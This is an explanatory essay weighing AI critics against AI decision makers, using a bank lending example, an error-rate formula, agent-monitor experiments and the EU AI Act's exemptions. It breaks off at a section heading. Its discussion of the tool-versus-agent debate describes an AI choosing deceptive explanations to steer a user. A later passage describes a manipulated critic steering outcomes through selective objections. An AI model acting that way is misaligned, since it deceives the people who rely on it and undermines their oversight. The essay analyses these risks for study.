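# Is an AI that criticises human work safer than an AI that makes the decisions?

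## AI critics, AI decision makers and the case for preferring the critic

A bank can use AI in its lending in more than one way. Traditionally, a loan officer reads the application and decides whether to approve it. The bank can add an AI system that reviews the file and the officer's decision and comments on both. It might point out that the applicant's bonus appears twice in the income figure, or that the officer has overlooked a second mortgage. The officer can then change the decision or leave it alone. Or the bank can let the AI system approve and refuse loans itself, with no human looking at a case unless the applicant complains.

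A critic is an AI system that comments on someone else's work or decision but cannot itself put the decision into effect. The decision maker is the person or system whose choice takes effect unless someone reverses it. When an AI comments on a loan officer's decision, the officer is still the decision maker, but an AI that approves loans unattended is the decision maker itself.

Many organisations assume that an AI critic carries less risk than an AI decision maker. The European Union's AI Act partly reflects this assumption, since it exempts some systems that only check finished human work from its high-risk rules. Whether the assumption is right depends largely on the critic's influence, meaning how much decisions made with the critic differ from those that would have been made without it. Suppose a bank officer working alone would approve 60 applications out of 100, but approves 52 with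 a critic. If nine approvals became refusals and one refusal became an approval, the critic changed ten decisions, although the number of approvals fell by only eight. This count does not show whether the changes were improvements. If the officer accepts every objection without reading it, the critic decides every case in which it objects, even if the officer formally has the final say.

### Language models and the trouble with rating them

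Most of the critics discussed here are language models, programs that calculate how probable each possible next word is, given the text so far. A language model writes by picking a word, adding it to the text and repeating the calculation. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), an announcement from LawZero, a Canadian AI safety non-profit, describes the usual training in two stages. The model first learns to imitate a vast amount of human writing, then receives rewards for answers that users approve. In the second stage, training on human ratings, people score or compare answers, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make the kinds of answer they rate highly more likely.

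Raters reward work that looks good to them, which is a problem when the work is hard to judge. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) gives the examples of finding every bug in a codebase or every factual error in a long essay. People consistently miss some of these errors, so a model trained on their ratings can learn to produce work that looks right but contains those errors. Scalable oversight refers to methods that help people judge AI output they could not reliably judge unaided. One of the simpler methods is to give the rater an AI critic.

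OpenAI tested whether AI critiques help people find flaws in summaries of short stories, Wikipedia articles and other texts. One group of raters saw eight model-written critiques beside each summary, and a control group saw none. The assisted raters found 50% more flaws in summaries written by a model. The researchers also asked people to write summaries containing important but subtle flaws. Raters found the planted flaw 27% of the time without critiques and 45% of the time with them, so even the assisted raters missed more than half. Summaries are also a fairly easy test, since a person needs only about ten minutes to evaluate one. OpenAI later applied the approach to computer code with a critic named CriticGPT.

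### Four arguments for the critic

An AI critic's mistakes do harm only if they get past a person. Suppose the critic reports a flaw that does not exist in ten files out of a hundred, and the officer believes one in five of these reports. Two files go wrong, whereas an AI that acted on the same ten mistakes unsupervised would spoil all ten. This argument is strong, but only if the person can tell good objections from bad. An officer who believes all ten false reports spoils as many files as the unsupervised AI, and one who dismisses sound objections along with false ones avoids the critic's errors but gains nothing from its successes. In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012), the AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky uses the chess computer Deep Blue to show how a person can lack this ability. If the computer recommends a pawn move and the player asks why, the full answer is a search tree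 with billions of branches, so the player can accept or reject the advice but cannot really assess it.

The next argument is that checking is often easier than making. Filling in a large sudoku may take an hour, while confirming that a completed grid obeys the rules takes a minute or two. Using an AI as a critic makes both jobs easier, because the critic only has to find a fault in the decision, without doing the officer's whole job, and the officer only has to confirm the fault. If the critic reports a double-counted bonus, the officer can check the payslip. OpenAI's raters probably did better for much the same reason.

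But the officer has to be able to check the fault. If the critic objects that the applicant's trade will shrink next year, the officer can't check that against a payslip. It is even harder to check a critic that raises no objection, because the officer must go through the entire file again to see whether it missed something, which is the work the critic was supposed to save. The critic's silence can also mislead. OpenAI found that its models were better at recognising that their own answers were flawed than at writing critiques that identified the flaws, and the gap did not appear to narrow in larger models.

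People can also ignore a critic's objection, which has no effect until somebody acts on it. When an automated lender refuses an application, the refusal stands until somebody reverses it. If a bank discovers that its critic is unreliable, it can tell its officers the same day to stop reading the comments. It may have to revisit some files, but it has no automated decisions to reverse.

An officer's freedom to ignore an AI critic depends on the consequences of ignoring it. A driver can reject a navigation app's route without consequence, but if a loan officer overrides a warning and the borrower later defaults, the override is on record. This puts pressure on officers to heed warnings even without a formal rule, and requiring a written reason for every override would add to it. The bank learns of a bad loan when the payments stop, but it seldom learns that an officer refused a good borrower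 because of a false objection, since that borrower goes elsewhere. Officers will therefore probably give way more readily to objections to approving a loan than to objections to refusing one, even if the critic is equally reliable about both.

The last argument comes from security engineering. A critic only has to read the file and write a comment, so it can work without the power to act or a password for the payments system. If it malfunctions or an outsider tampers with it, the worst it can do directly is produce bad text. Restricting what an AI can do is a standard precaution, and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the ways to make capable systems less dangerous.

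An experiment with chess players suggests that an AI's words alone can influence people's decisions quite a lot, although the case for preferring the critic assumes they do little. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues at INSEAD, Wharton and the University of Pennsylvania had about 300 players from 55 countries play full games. In some games, an AI revealed the best move at certain critical moments. In others, it flagged the same moments as important but recommended nothing, and in the rest the players had no help. The flag alone improved play at the flagged moment and in the moves that followed. For expert players, it gave over 70% of the benefit of being told the move. Players who were told the move did best at that moment but played worse once the help stopped, making more mistakes and taking longer to decide.

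Both kinds of signal were better than no AI, so the experiment supports the view that critics can help. But it weakens the claim that a system without power has little effect. A message with no recommendation changed what experts did, and a message with one changed moves on which the AI had not commented. The chess AI was extremely accurate, but an inaccurate critic could influence people in the same way. Anchoring, the tendency for a judgement people see first to pull their own towards it, might strengthen that influence.

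These assumptions tend to fail together. An officer who cannot check a fault also cannot tell good objections from bad. Overriding an objection that nobody can show to be wrong is risky, so the critic has more influence in the cases where there is least reason to rely on it. Those are often the hard cases for which a bank would want a critic.

### The older dispute over oracles and tools

AI theorists debated a broader version of this question years before language models were sold commercially. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined "oracle AI", a system that acts on the world only by answering questions. They assumed it would be more intelligent than people and reviewed ways to control it. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous.

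Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed "tool AI", modelled on Google Maps, in an argument that a forum post reproduces as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* (2012). He thought the oracle debate had started from the wrong picture, a machine locked in a box with goals of its own. A tool and an agent both first calculate the action that scores best on some measure. The agent then executes that action, while the tool displays it, with the reasoning and the alternatives, for the user to take up or "discard as I wish". Neither of the tool's steps is an instruction to maximise anything, so Karnofsky saw no reason to expect the display to deceive. He added that nearly all existing software already worked this way or could easily do so.

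Yudkowsky answered that the problem lies in the display step. A plan can be explained to a person in many ways, and the system needs a criterion for choosing among them. If the criterion is whether the person ends up doing what the system scores as good, a false explanation that leads there will score higher than a true one that does not. The phrase "just make suggestions" still has to be specified correctly in mathematics. The point applies fairly directly to critics, because training on human ratings selects for objections that raters approve of, which overlap with true objections but are not the same. Yudkowsky also disputed the claim about software, since a car adjusts its fuel mixture without asking the driver.

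The most important objection for an organisation choosing a critic today is that the critic may later be turned into a decision maker. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern argues that tools tend to be turned into agents because agents are more profitable and more capable. If a human accounts for half the time that a trading decision takes, better software can at most double the speed, so a competitor who removes the human wins. An agent can also choose which data to gather and which experiments to run, so it learns things that a passive tool does not. And since an agent can always decline to act, Gwern reasons that it should do at least as well as the tool, given enough data to learn when acting helps. A short forum post, *Tools want to become agents*, reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason, which is that when someone asks a tool for the best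 plan, that plan may well be to use the tool itself as an agent.

Gwern's most telling example is "advanced chess", in which people play with computer help, because the computer began as a critic. Grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to check for blunders. By the early 2000s, players were leaving most of the play to computers and choosing among the suggested moves. From about 2007, human slips, some as trivial as a misplaced click, increasingly decided games, and the human contribution shrank to preparing openings. Nobody had decided at the outset to put the computer in charge. Chess suits Gwern's argument because every game ends in an undisputed result and no regulator insists on a human player. Lending has slower feedback and more legal constraints. Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters can delay the change, but he expects the pressure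 for it to remain.

Karnofsky partly changed his mind. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), he withdrew his earlier guess that the distinction between tools and agents was a likely reason why AI experts seemed unworried. His longer account, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, adds that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding the results of its actions, might make an effective agent much easier to build than an effective tool. He still saw some potential in the tool approach, but now thought it more likely to prove infeasible.

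Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who founded LawZero, has since proposed a more mathematical version of the idea, a "Scientist AI" that estimates how likely statements are to be true and has no goals. One of its intended jobs is to act as a guardrail by double-checking the actions that AI agents propose. In the version that Bengio and colleagues describe, however, the system also decides whether to allow an action, which makes it a decision maker, at least over what does not happen. Bengio also recognises the commercial pull that Gwern described. He told Fortune (2026) that the pressure to automate work is "irresistible", and in an interview with Rob Wiblin, recorded in April 2026, he acknowledged that the world is demanding agents and named an agentic version of Scientist AI as the next step after the guardrail.

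LawZero published its formal safety case that July, arguing that, under stated conditions, training is extremely unlikely to give the predictor hidden goals. The argument does not cover deliberate misuse, agentic systems built on the predictor, or one-off honest mistakes. A bank that used a critic in its lending department would encounter such mistakes every week.

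## Calculating whether a critic reduces errors

A bank can weigh such mistakes against the critic's successes by comparing decisions made with and without the critic. Suppose the same loan officers could decide the same 1,000 applications twice, once alone and once with the critic's comments. Alone, they get 100 wrong. With the critic, they get 50 of those 100 right, but they also get 27 of the other 900 wrong because they believe hallucinated flaws, which are faults that the critic reports but that do not exist.

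| | Right with the critic | Wrong with the critic |
|---|---|---|
| **Right without the critic** | 873 | 27 |
| **Wrong without the critic** | 50 | 50 |

The officers make 77 errors instead of 100. Three rates are enough to calculate this:

- The base error rate, p, is the share of cases that would go wrong without the critic (here 10%).
- The recovery rate, r, is the share of those would-be errors that come out right because of the critic (50%).
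- The disruption rate, d, is the share of would-be correct cases that go wrong because of the critic (3%).

The critic rescues a share p·r of all cases and spoils a share (1 − p)·d, so:

change in success rate = p·r − (1 − p)·d

With the bank's figures, the reduction is 5 minus 2.7 percentage points, so errors fall from 10% to 7.7%. If d is 6% instead of 3%, the critic spoils 54 sound decisions and still rescues only 50 bad ones, so errors rise to 10.4%. Setting the change to zero and solving for p shows that the critic reduces errors only if p > d/(r + d). With r at 50%, this threshold is about 5.7% when d is 3% and about 10.7% when d is 6%.

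Three papers from 2026 give this formula. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues) applies it to critics that watch over AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task in many steps. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich) applies it to any extra step in a chain of AI calls, and *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang) applies it to language models that revise their own answers. The formula is simple arithmetic and always holds for a completed table, but it is hard to find the right rates to put into it.

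### Why a small disruption rate matters

The officers make nine sound decisions for every bad one, so one percentage point of disruption cancels nine points of recovery. The imbalance grows as people get better at their work. Reitich points out that when 95% of cases already succeed, no recovery rate can make up for a disruption rate above 1 in 19, or about 5.3%. An improvement in the officers' work can therefore make a helpful critic harmful. If training halves their error rate to 5%, the same critic that used to help them (r = 50%, d = 3%) raises their errors slightly, to 5.35%.

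An overall improvement can also hide many new errors. Zhang found that a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, gained 25.5 points on a set of maths problems by revising its answers, but spoiled 19% of the answers it had first got right. Reitich gave one model another model's worked solutions to 500 arithmetic problems. After seeing them, the model corrected 32 wrong answers but changed 114 right answers to wrong ones.

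Both r and d depend on the officers as well as the critic. If the critic spots 70% of the officers' errors and they act on 70% of those warnings, r is about 50%. If it reports a hallucinated flaw in 6% of sound files and the officers believe half of those reports, d is 3%. People may not be very good at telling correct reports from hallucinated ones. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a study of how people use AI advice, participants followed about 72% of correct advice and 61% of wrong advice. Some versions of the interface led them to follow more advice, but the share of wrong advice they followed rose about as fast as the share of correct advice. If r and d grow in the same proportion, the threshold stays the same, and persuading officers to act on more of the critic's reports would only increase whatever net benefit or harm it already causes.

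Using the critic only on hard cases can reduce errors more than using it on every case. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 applications are hard, and the officers get 40% of those and 2.5% of the other 800 wrong, which is still 100 errors in all. The worse critic, with d at 6%, raises the total to 104 if it comments on every application, but lowers it to about 67 if it comments only on the hard ones. This assumes that r and d are the same for both groups, which is optimistic because officers are less able to check an objection in a hard case.

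### Comparing the critic with an AI decision maker

Suppose the bank could instead let an AI decide the applications by itself, and that this AI errs in 5% of cases. It would make 50 errors per 1,000 applications, compared with 77 for the officers with their critic. At a recovery rate of 50%, the officers could match the AI only if the critic never led them to change a correct decision to a wrong one.

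In *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), 101 American physicians wrote plans for cases that general doctors had referred to specialists. Access to an AI assistant improved the plans, but the assisted physicians still scored lower than many AI systems working alone. They often left out good suggestions the assistant had made. Including all its suggestions would have raised their scores above the assistant's.

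A simple count treats all errors as equally bad, but weighting them by severity can reverse the ranking. Suppose 2 of the 77 errors made by the officers with the critic are severe, such as a loan that ruins the borrower, compared with 6 of the AI's 50. Wu and colleagues give mild, moderate and severe harms weights of 1, 8 and 24. If the bank counts each severe error as 24 and every other error as 1, the officers score 75 + 48 = 123 and the AI scores 44 + 144 = 188, so the officers do better. The AI has the lower score only if a severe error counts for less than about eight ordinary ones.

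These numbers are invented, and the officers could just as well be the ones making the severe errors. The weights are also a choice. Wu and colleagues picked theirs because those weights gave a stable ranking of AI systems, so a bank would have to set its own based on what its errors cost. It should include errors of omission. In the medical cases, more than 80% of the AI systems' severe errors were failures to recommend something, and a critic that doesn't mention a serious fault makes a similar error.

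Whether the critic is worth using can also depend on how serious the errors are. Zhang suggests multiplying the disruption term by the harm of a new error relative to that of a corrected one. The bank's critic removes 50 errors and adds 27, so it stops being worthwhile once an added error does about 1.85 times as much harm as a removed one. That ratio may depend on whose losses are counted, since the bank loses only some interest when a false objection turns a sound approval into a refusal, while the applicant may lose a house.

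### The Intervention Paradox

Vasudev and colleagues at the AI company Writer tested whether a critic that is good at predicting failure is also good at preventing it. They trained a small language model on 7,636 steps from AI agents' attempts at tasks, labelling each step by whether the attempt eventually succeeded. They then tested its predictions on tasks that were not in its training data.

The critic's AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) was 0.94. This means the critic had a 94% chance of giving a randomly chosen failure a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect critic would score 1, so 0.94 is very good. But AUROC does not measure what an agent does after a warning.

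The researchers tested the critic with three agents, each running on a different language model. When the critic estimated the chance of failure at more than 60%, the system undid the agent's last action and let it try again in some runs, and in others it left the action in place and added a warning that it might lead to failure. The critic could step in up to three times per task. The researchers also tried both methods with adjusted risk scores, which made four versions in all.

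They used three benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks: 100 questions from HotPotQA, which require combining several facts; 30 tasks from GAIA, which tests general assistants on jobs such as web research; and 202 tasks from ALFWorld, a simulation of household chores. The table gives the best result from the four versions of the critic.

| Benchmark | Agent's model | Success alone | Best success with critic | Change (points) |
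|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 54.7% | −2.3 |
| HotPotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% | 0.0 |
| HotPotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.5% | −25.5 |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 14.5% | −4.4 |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 31.1% | −3.3 |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 16.7% | −30.0 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 8.6% | +2.8 |
| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 15.8% | +1.1 |
| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 16.6% | +0.5 |

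Even the best version of the critic lowered the MiniMax agent's HotPotQA score by about 26 points. The critic improved results only on ALFWorld, where the agents already failed nearly always and it had few successes to disrupt. The largest gain, 2.8 points, is statistically significant but smaller than the roughly four points the experiment could reliably detect, so the researchers treat it as indicating the direction of the effect rather than its precise size. On HotPotQA, warnings did slightly more damage than undoing actions, so removing the critic's power to undo actions did not make it safer.

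All the disruptions came from interventions in the first step or two, when the agent already had the right answer. One question asked which star of the sitcom *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*. The agent already had the answer, but the critic intervened and the agent began to search. The search triggered another intervention, and the agent ran out of steps without answering. The MiniMax agent left 3% of the HotPotQA questions unanswered when working alone and 46% with the critic.

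Most of the harm seems to have come from the interruptions themselves. The Qwen agent answered 57% of the HotPotQA questions correctly on its own and 51% with one version of the critic. When the researchers interrupted it equally often but at random, it got 49%. A critic with 23 times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) predicted failure no better than the small one.

The researchers also calculated what a perfect predictor would achieve on HotPotQA by counting only interventions in attempts that would otherwise fail, which sets d to zero in the formula. The gains were only 4 to 8 points. The Qwen agent failed 43% of the questions and gained 7.7 points, which implies a recovery rate of about 18%, so more than four in five of the failing attempts would still have failed even with perfect warnings. Letting the agent try each question twice and always picking the better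 attempt would have gained 11 points.

Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks before deploying a critic. In their own 50-task pilot on ALFWorld, the Qwen agent failed about 89% of the time, r was about 12% and d was about 56%, which put the threshold at about 82%. Because the failure rate was above the threshold, the formula predicted that the critic would help, and it did in the full test. But a pilot this small gives rough estimates, especially of the disruption rate, because the agent succeeded alone on only about five of the 50 tasks in each run.

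The study's other estimates of r and d are harder to trust, and the success rates in the table are a safer guide. In the pooled figures for HotPotQA and GAIA, the critic rescued 58 of the GLM agent's attempts and spoiled 13, which would be a clear improvement. Yet no version of the critic raised that agent's average success on either benchmark.

Later work suggests that a better critic can avoid much of this damage. *Opera* (Mei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a critic for coding agents that must name a specific fault and cite evidence for it. A second check discards objections that the evidence does not support. With a much stronger model as the critic, the system raised agents' success rates by up to 15 points. One agent's score on a coding benchmark rose from 75% to about 79%, although results varied by a few points between runs. With an initial failure rate of 25%, a gain is possible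 only if r is more than three times d. Removing the checks on objections cut the gain on another benchmark from 7.9 points to 2.6. There was still a trade-off, as stronger agents recovered from more failures because of the critic but also spoiled more tasks they would have solved alone.

A critic can also help by intervening only when it expects a benefit. In *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (2026), a system that did this with an agent's work rescued 11 of 300 attempts and spoiled 2.

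### From AI agents to people

In all these experiments, critics reviewed AI agents in the middle of a task. The formula also applies to people, because it uses only counts of outcomes, but the measured rates do not. A loan officer can read a warning, check the payslip and keep the original decision, and has no fixed limit on the number of steps. Rates for people have to be measured on people doing the work in question, as in the trial of an AI checker in Kenyan clinics discussed later.

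Some evidence suggests that AI advice can disrupt experts' judgement as well. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Two weeks later, they repeated the task with an AI's estimate in view. Their estimates became more accurate on average. But in about 7% of the assisted assessments, an expert moved from the right side of a clinically important cut-off to the wrong side after seeing a wrong AI estimate.

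That 7% is a share of all the assessments, but d is a share of only those the experts had first got right, so d would be higher. On the other hand, people's estimates vary from one day to the next, so some of these experts might have changed their minds without the AI.

A bank faces the same problem, because it cannot see how an officer would have decided a file without the critic. It can withhold the critic from randomly chosen cases, as a later section explains, but comparing the totals gives only the net effect, not how many errors the critic corrected and how many it introduced. Reitich shows how widely those two numbers can vary for the same net effect. In an earlier experiment, GPT-4 revised its answers to 200 maths problems, and the number of correct answers fell from 191 to 183. It may have corrected none of its nine errors and spoiled eight right answers, or corrected all nine and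 spoiled 17.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula gives an average, so it cannot show whether errors are scattered or fall on the same people. The disruption rate for sound applications could be 3% in either case. If 100 human reviewers each have that rate, their mistakes will often affect different applicants, and someone refused at one bank can try another. But if every bank uses the same critic and it misreads a certain kind of payslip, people with that payslip will have trouble at every bank.

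Using critics from different companies helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Struber and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve.

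Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of its applicants. If 20 firms ranked people independently and at random, almost everyone would get an interview somewhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% of applicants got no interview. Some of them may have been unsuitable. But *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed mathematically that a shared algorithm can lower the overall quality of decisions even if it is more accurate in each case.

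The critic and the person may also share blind spots. The bank's measurement of r already reflects this if it uses errors that officers really make. Planting errors in files may overstate the critic's performance, because the planted errors may be easier for the critic to find than the ones officers miss. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), people and an AI model answered the same questions with similar accuracy. The correlation between their errors was 0.41, compared with 0.60 for two AI models, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. So people and AI share blind spots, but fewer than two AIs do, which is a reason for caution when an AI has drafted the work that the critic reviews. Mei and colleagues found that a weak coding agent gained at most 2.7 points when its own model acted as the critic, but at least 12.4 points with a stronger model.

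People can become too confident when a critic shares their blind spots. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person who treats agreement with an AI as independent confirmation, even though both rely on overlapping information. For example, a loan officer may feel more confident in an approval because the critic raised no objection, when both relied on the same misleading document.

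Finally, the rates change over time. An officer who has seen many good objections may start to accept them without checking, which raises both r and d. One who has seen too many false alarms may stop reading objections, which lowers both. Officers may also take less care because they expect the critic to catch their mistakes. If the error rate in their first decisions rises from 10% to 15%, the critic with r at 50% and d at 3% only brings it back to about 10%. Workload can also matter. Under time pressure, the pathologists in Rosbach and colleagues' study relied more on the AI's estimates. Wrong estimates did not mislead them more often, but the resulting errors were larger.

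## Choosing what force an objection has

How often officers act on the critic's objections depends partly on what the bank requires when the critic objects. The bank can let officers ignore the objection, make them answer it, or hold the loan until someone more senior agrees. This choice affects how many objections take effect, and so changes both the recovery rate and the disruption rate, but it doesn't make the critic better at finding faults.

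### Six levels of force

| Level | What the objection does | Who bears the cost of disagreeing | When the critic is silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optional comment | The officer may open it | Nobody | The decision stands, and an officer who never opens comments notices no difference |
| Compulsory comment | The officer must open it before finishing | The officer, for a few seconds | The decision stands, and the officer may take the silence as reassurance |
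| Written answer | The officer must change the decision or explain in writing why not | The officer, who spends the time and goes on record | The decision stands without an explanation |
| Liftable block | The decision waits until a senior person releases it | The officer, the senior person and the waiting applicant | The decision stands, and no senior person sees it |
| Veto | The decision cannot go ahead | The applicant, because nobody at the bank can lift the veto | The decision stands |
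| Automatic overruling | The system replaces the decision with its own | The applicant, who has to complain | The decision stands |

The AI checker in Kenyan clinics uses the two lowest levels, since clinicians may open its yellow alerts and must open its red ones.

At the fourth level, the critic becomes a decision maker, because a loan it blocks stays blocked unless a person reverses the decision. The right to lift a block may protect applicants less than it appears to, because an officer has to contest the block and then senior staff have to lift it. If officers contest half of the false blocks and senior staff lift half of those, three in four false blocks remain.

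A veto has the same effect as automatic overruling when a decision has only two possible outcomes. Vetoing the approval of a loan, for example, means refusing it. The difference matters more when there are many options. If the critic vetoes a doctor's treatment plan, the doctor can write another, whereas automatic overruling would impose one. A bank could also limit the veto to approvals. The critic could then never cause a bad loan, but all the harm from its false objections would fall on applicants, and it could not help good borrowers whom officers wrongly refuse.

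The last column hardly changes because, at every level, the officer's decision stands when the critic is silent. Giving objections more force therefore can't correct errors the critic misses. If the critic spots 70 of the officers' 100 errors, the other 30 go through even when its objections automatically overrule the officer. More force may also make silence more misleading, because an officer who knows the critic can block loans with serious faults has some reason to assume that an unblocked file has been checked.

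Under a liftable block, the critic also determines which files senior staff see. A faulty or manipulated critic could therefore steer outcomes by objecting selectively, which a later section covers. The bank can monitor the critic by sending senior staff a random sample of the files that drew no objection, but this will not correct many wrong decisions. If 876 such files contain 30 errors, a sample of 50 will contain fewer than two on average.

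### When more force reduces errors

The earlier example assumed that the critic spots 70% of the officers' errors and reports a hallucinated flaw in 6% of sound files. In 1,000 applications, it therefore raises 70 true objections and 54 false ones. The officers acted on about 70% of the true objections and half of the false ones. If the bank makes every objection binding, all 124 take effect.

| Per 1,000 applications | Officers judge each objection | Every objection takes effect |
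|---|---|---|
| Errors corrected | 50 | 70 |
| Sound decisions spoiled | 27 | 54 |
| Errors remaining in total | 77 | 84 |

Binding objections correct 20 more errors but turn 27 more sound decisions into errors, so the bank ends up with seven more errors than when officers use their judgement. The result would reverse if the critic reported hallucinated flaws in only 2% of sound files. If officers still believed half of them, the bank would end up with 59 errors when officers use their judgement and 48 when objections are binding. With the other figures unchanged, the two arrangements produce the same number of errors when the critic reports hallucinated flaws in about 4.4% of sound files.

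So the right level of force depends on whether officers are more likely to reject a false objection than a true one. The bank could also vary the level by objection. It could require officers to answer objections they can check against a document, such as one about a double-counted bonus, and treat predictions about the applicant's trade as comments they don't have to answer.

Two hospital trials of drug alerts, both led by Brian Strom at the University of Pennsylvania and published in 2010, show that force can have uneven effects. The alerts used fixed rules, not AI, to warn about drugs that are risky to combine with warfarin, a blood thinner. In one trial, some clinicians got an alert that required a response and others got an ordinary passive alert. Requiring a response did not make clinicians more likely to drop the order. They did so after 25% of the alerts that required a response and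 28% of the passive ones.

The other trial tested an alert that almost completely blocked the order. Clinicians complied with 57% of these alerts, compared with 14% under the usual practice, but the researchers stopped the trial early because the block had delayed treatment that four patients needed. A bank that moves from compulsory comments to blocks could see a similar rise in compliance with both true and false objections.

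### How an advisory critic ends up deciding

Suppose the bank chooses the third level, which requires a written answer. The critic still only advises, and an officer may override it every time. But overriding an objection takes 20 minutes, because the officer has to gather evidence and write an explanation, while accepting it takes one minute.

If officers use their judgement as in the table, they override 47 of the 124 objections, which takes about 15 hours longer than accepting them all. That is worthwhile for the bank, which avoids seven errors for about two extra hours of work each. But an officer with a daily target has less reason to override, because each override uses time that could have gone to another file and probably earns the officer no credit.

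A simple model shows how sure an officer must be before overriding seems worthwhile. Let q be the probability, in the officer's view, that the objection is false. Let v be the value the officer puts on getting the decision right, t the extra time an override takes, and b the penalty for an override that turns out to be wrong, all measured in minutes of the officer's time. If the objection is false, overriding gains v. If it is true, overriding loses v and incurs b. The officer therefore overrides when v·q − (v + b)·(1 − q) is greater than t, which rearranges to:

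q > (v + b + t) / (2v + b)

The table assumes an officer who would give up an hour to get a decision right (v = 60).

| Situation | Extra time (t) | Penalty (b) | Confidence needed to override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both choices take equally long, no special blame | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Overriding takes 19 minutes longer | 19 | 0 | 66% |
| Only overriders are blamed | 0 | 300 | 86% |
| Both | 19 | 300 | 90% |

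With both pressures, the officer accepts an objection that is 85% likely to be false. An officer who would give up only 15 minutes to get a decision right never overrides an objection, even when certain it is false, because explaining the override takes longer than that.

The penalty of 300 minutes is invented, but the asymmetry behind it is realistic, because the bank sees the loans that default after an override and seldom hears about the good borrowers it refused. Officers under this pressure will gradually come to accept every objection, which leads to the same 84 errors as the binding critic even though nobody decided to make the critic binding. Managers would see very few overrides and might wrongly conclude that the critic was nearly always right.

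Requiring some effort to override an objection can be useful, though. In the example, officers dismissed about 20 true objections, and having to give a reason might have prevented some of those mistakes. The bank can keep that benefit by making accepting and overriding equally demanding. It could ask in both cases for a short note pointing to the document that confirms or refutes the fault. If each note takes five minutes, the 124 objections take about 10 hours, compared with 17 when an override takes 20 minutes and an acceptance takes one. Blame is harder to equalise. The bank could review a random sample of accepted objections alongside the overrides, and judge both on what the officer could have known at the time.

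### The EU AI Act's exemptions

The EU AI Act classifies an AI system as high-risk if its intended purpose is on a list of sensitive uses. One example on the European Commission's *AI Act* page is credit scoring that denies people a loan. Providers may still sell high-risk systems, but must meet requirements that include accuracy and human oversight.

Article 6(3) exempts systems that have a listed purpose but do not materially influence the outcome of decisions. A system has to meet one of four conditions. Two of them, for narrow procedural tasks and for preparatory work, mostly concern jobs such as sorting and indexing documents. The other two are closer to what a critic does:

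- Article 6(3)(b) covers a system intended to improve the result of a human activity that is already complete.
- Article 6(3)(c) covers a system intended to detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them. It must not be meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment "without proper human review".

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, explain how it interprets these conditions. The provider of a system, usually the company that develops it, assesses for itself whether a condition applies. The Commission wants providers to interpret the conditions narrowly and in light of the general test of material influence.

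Adding a human does not by itself lower a system's risk classification. According to the draft, human involvement cannot change a system's purpose, and the Act already requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The human role matters only as evidence that the system's task is procedural, preparatory or limited to improving finished work. An AI that scores loan applicants therefore does not become exempt just because an officer confirms each score.

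In the draft, the Commission notes that the legislators chose "improve" rather than "review" in Article 6(3)(b). It takes this to mean that the system may verify or refine the human result but must not be intended to produce a materially different one. A system that checks a person's decision and offers a substantially different solution falls outside the exemption. Systems that flag errors or contradictions in finished work, or that link each conclusion to the evidence for it, can qualify.

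For a bank, the timing and wording of the critic's comments could therefore matter. A critic that comments while the officer is still deciding has no completed activity to improve. One that reports after the decision that two figures do not match is much closer to the Commission's example. If it adds that the bank should refuse the loan, it proposes a different result. The exemption for preparatory work would not cover that comment either, because the draft excludes from it any system meant to produce a specific recommendation or evaluation of the case.

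Article 6(3)(c) lets a critic do slightly more. The Act's example is a system that looks for anomalies in a teacher's grading. A bank's equivalent might report that an officer has approved a loan with repayments at 45% of income, although the bank refused nine of the last ten applications like it. According to the draft, such a comparison may lead a person to change the original decision. But the system may only compare decisions, and must not work out criteria from the earlier ones and use them to propose a new assessment.

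The human review that follows must be "meaningful and comprehensive". The reviewer has to consider the system's result together with the material behind the first decision, and the system should describe the discrepancy as well as flag it. An officer who accepts an objection in one minute has probably not done such a review. The effort of overriding an objection could therefore undermine a legal exemption as well as the quality of decisions, although the legal test is what the provider intended, not how long officers actually take.

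### Is a flag that reverses decisions exempt?

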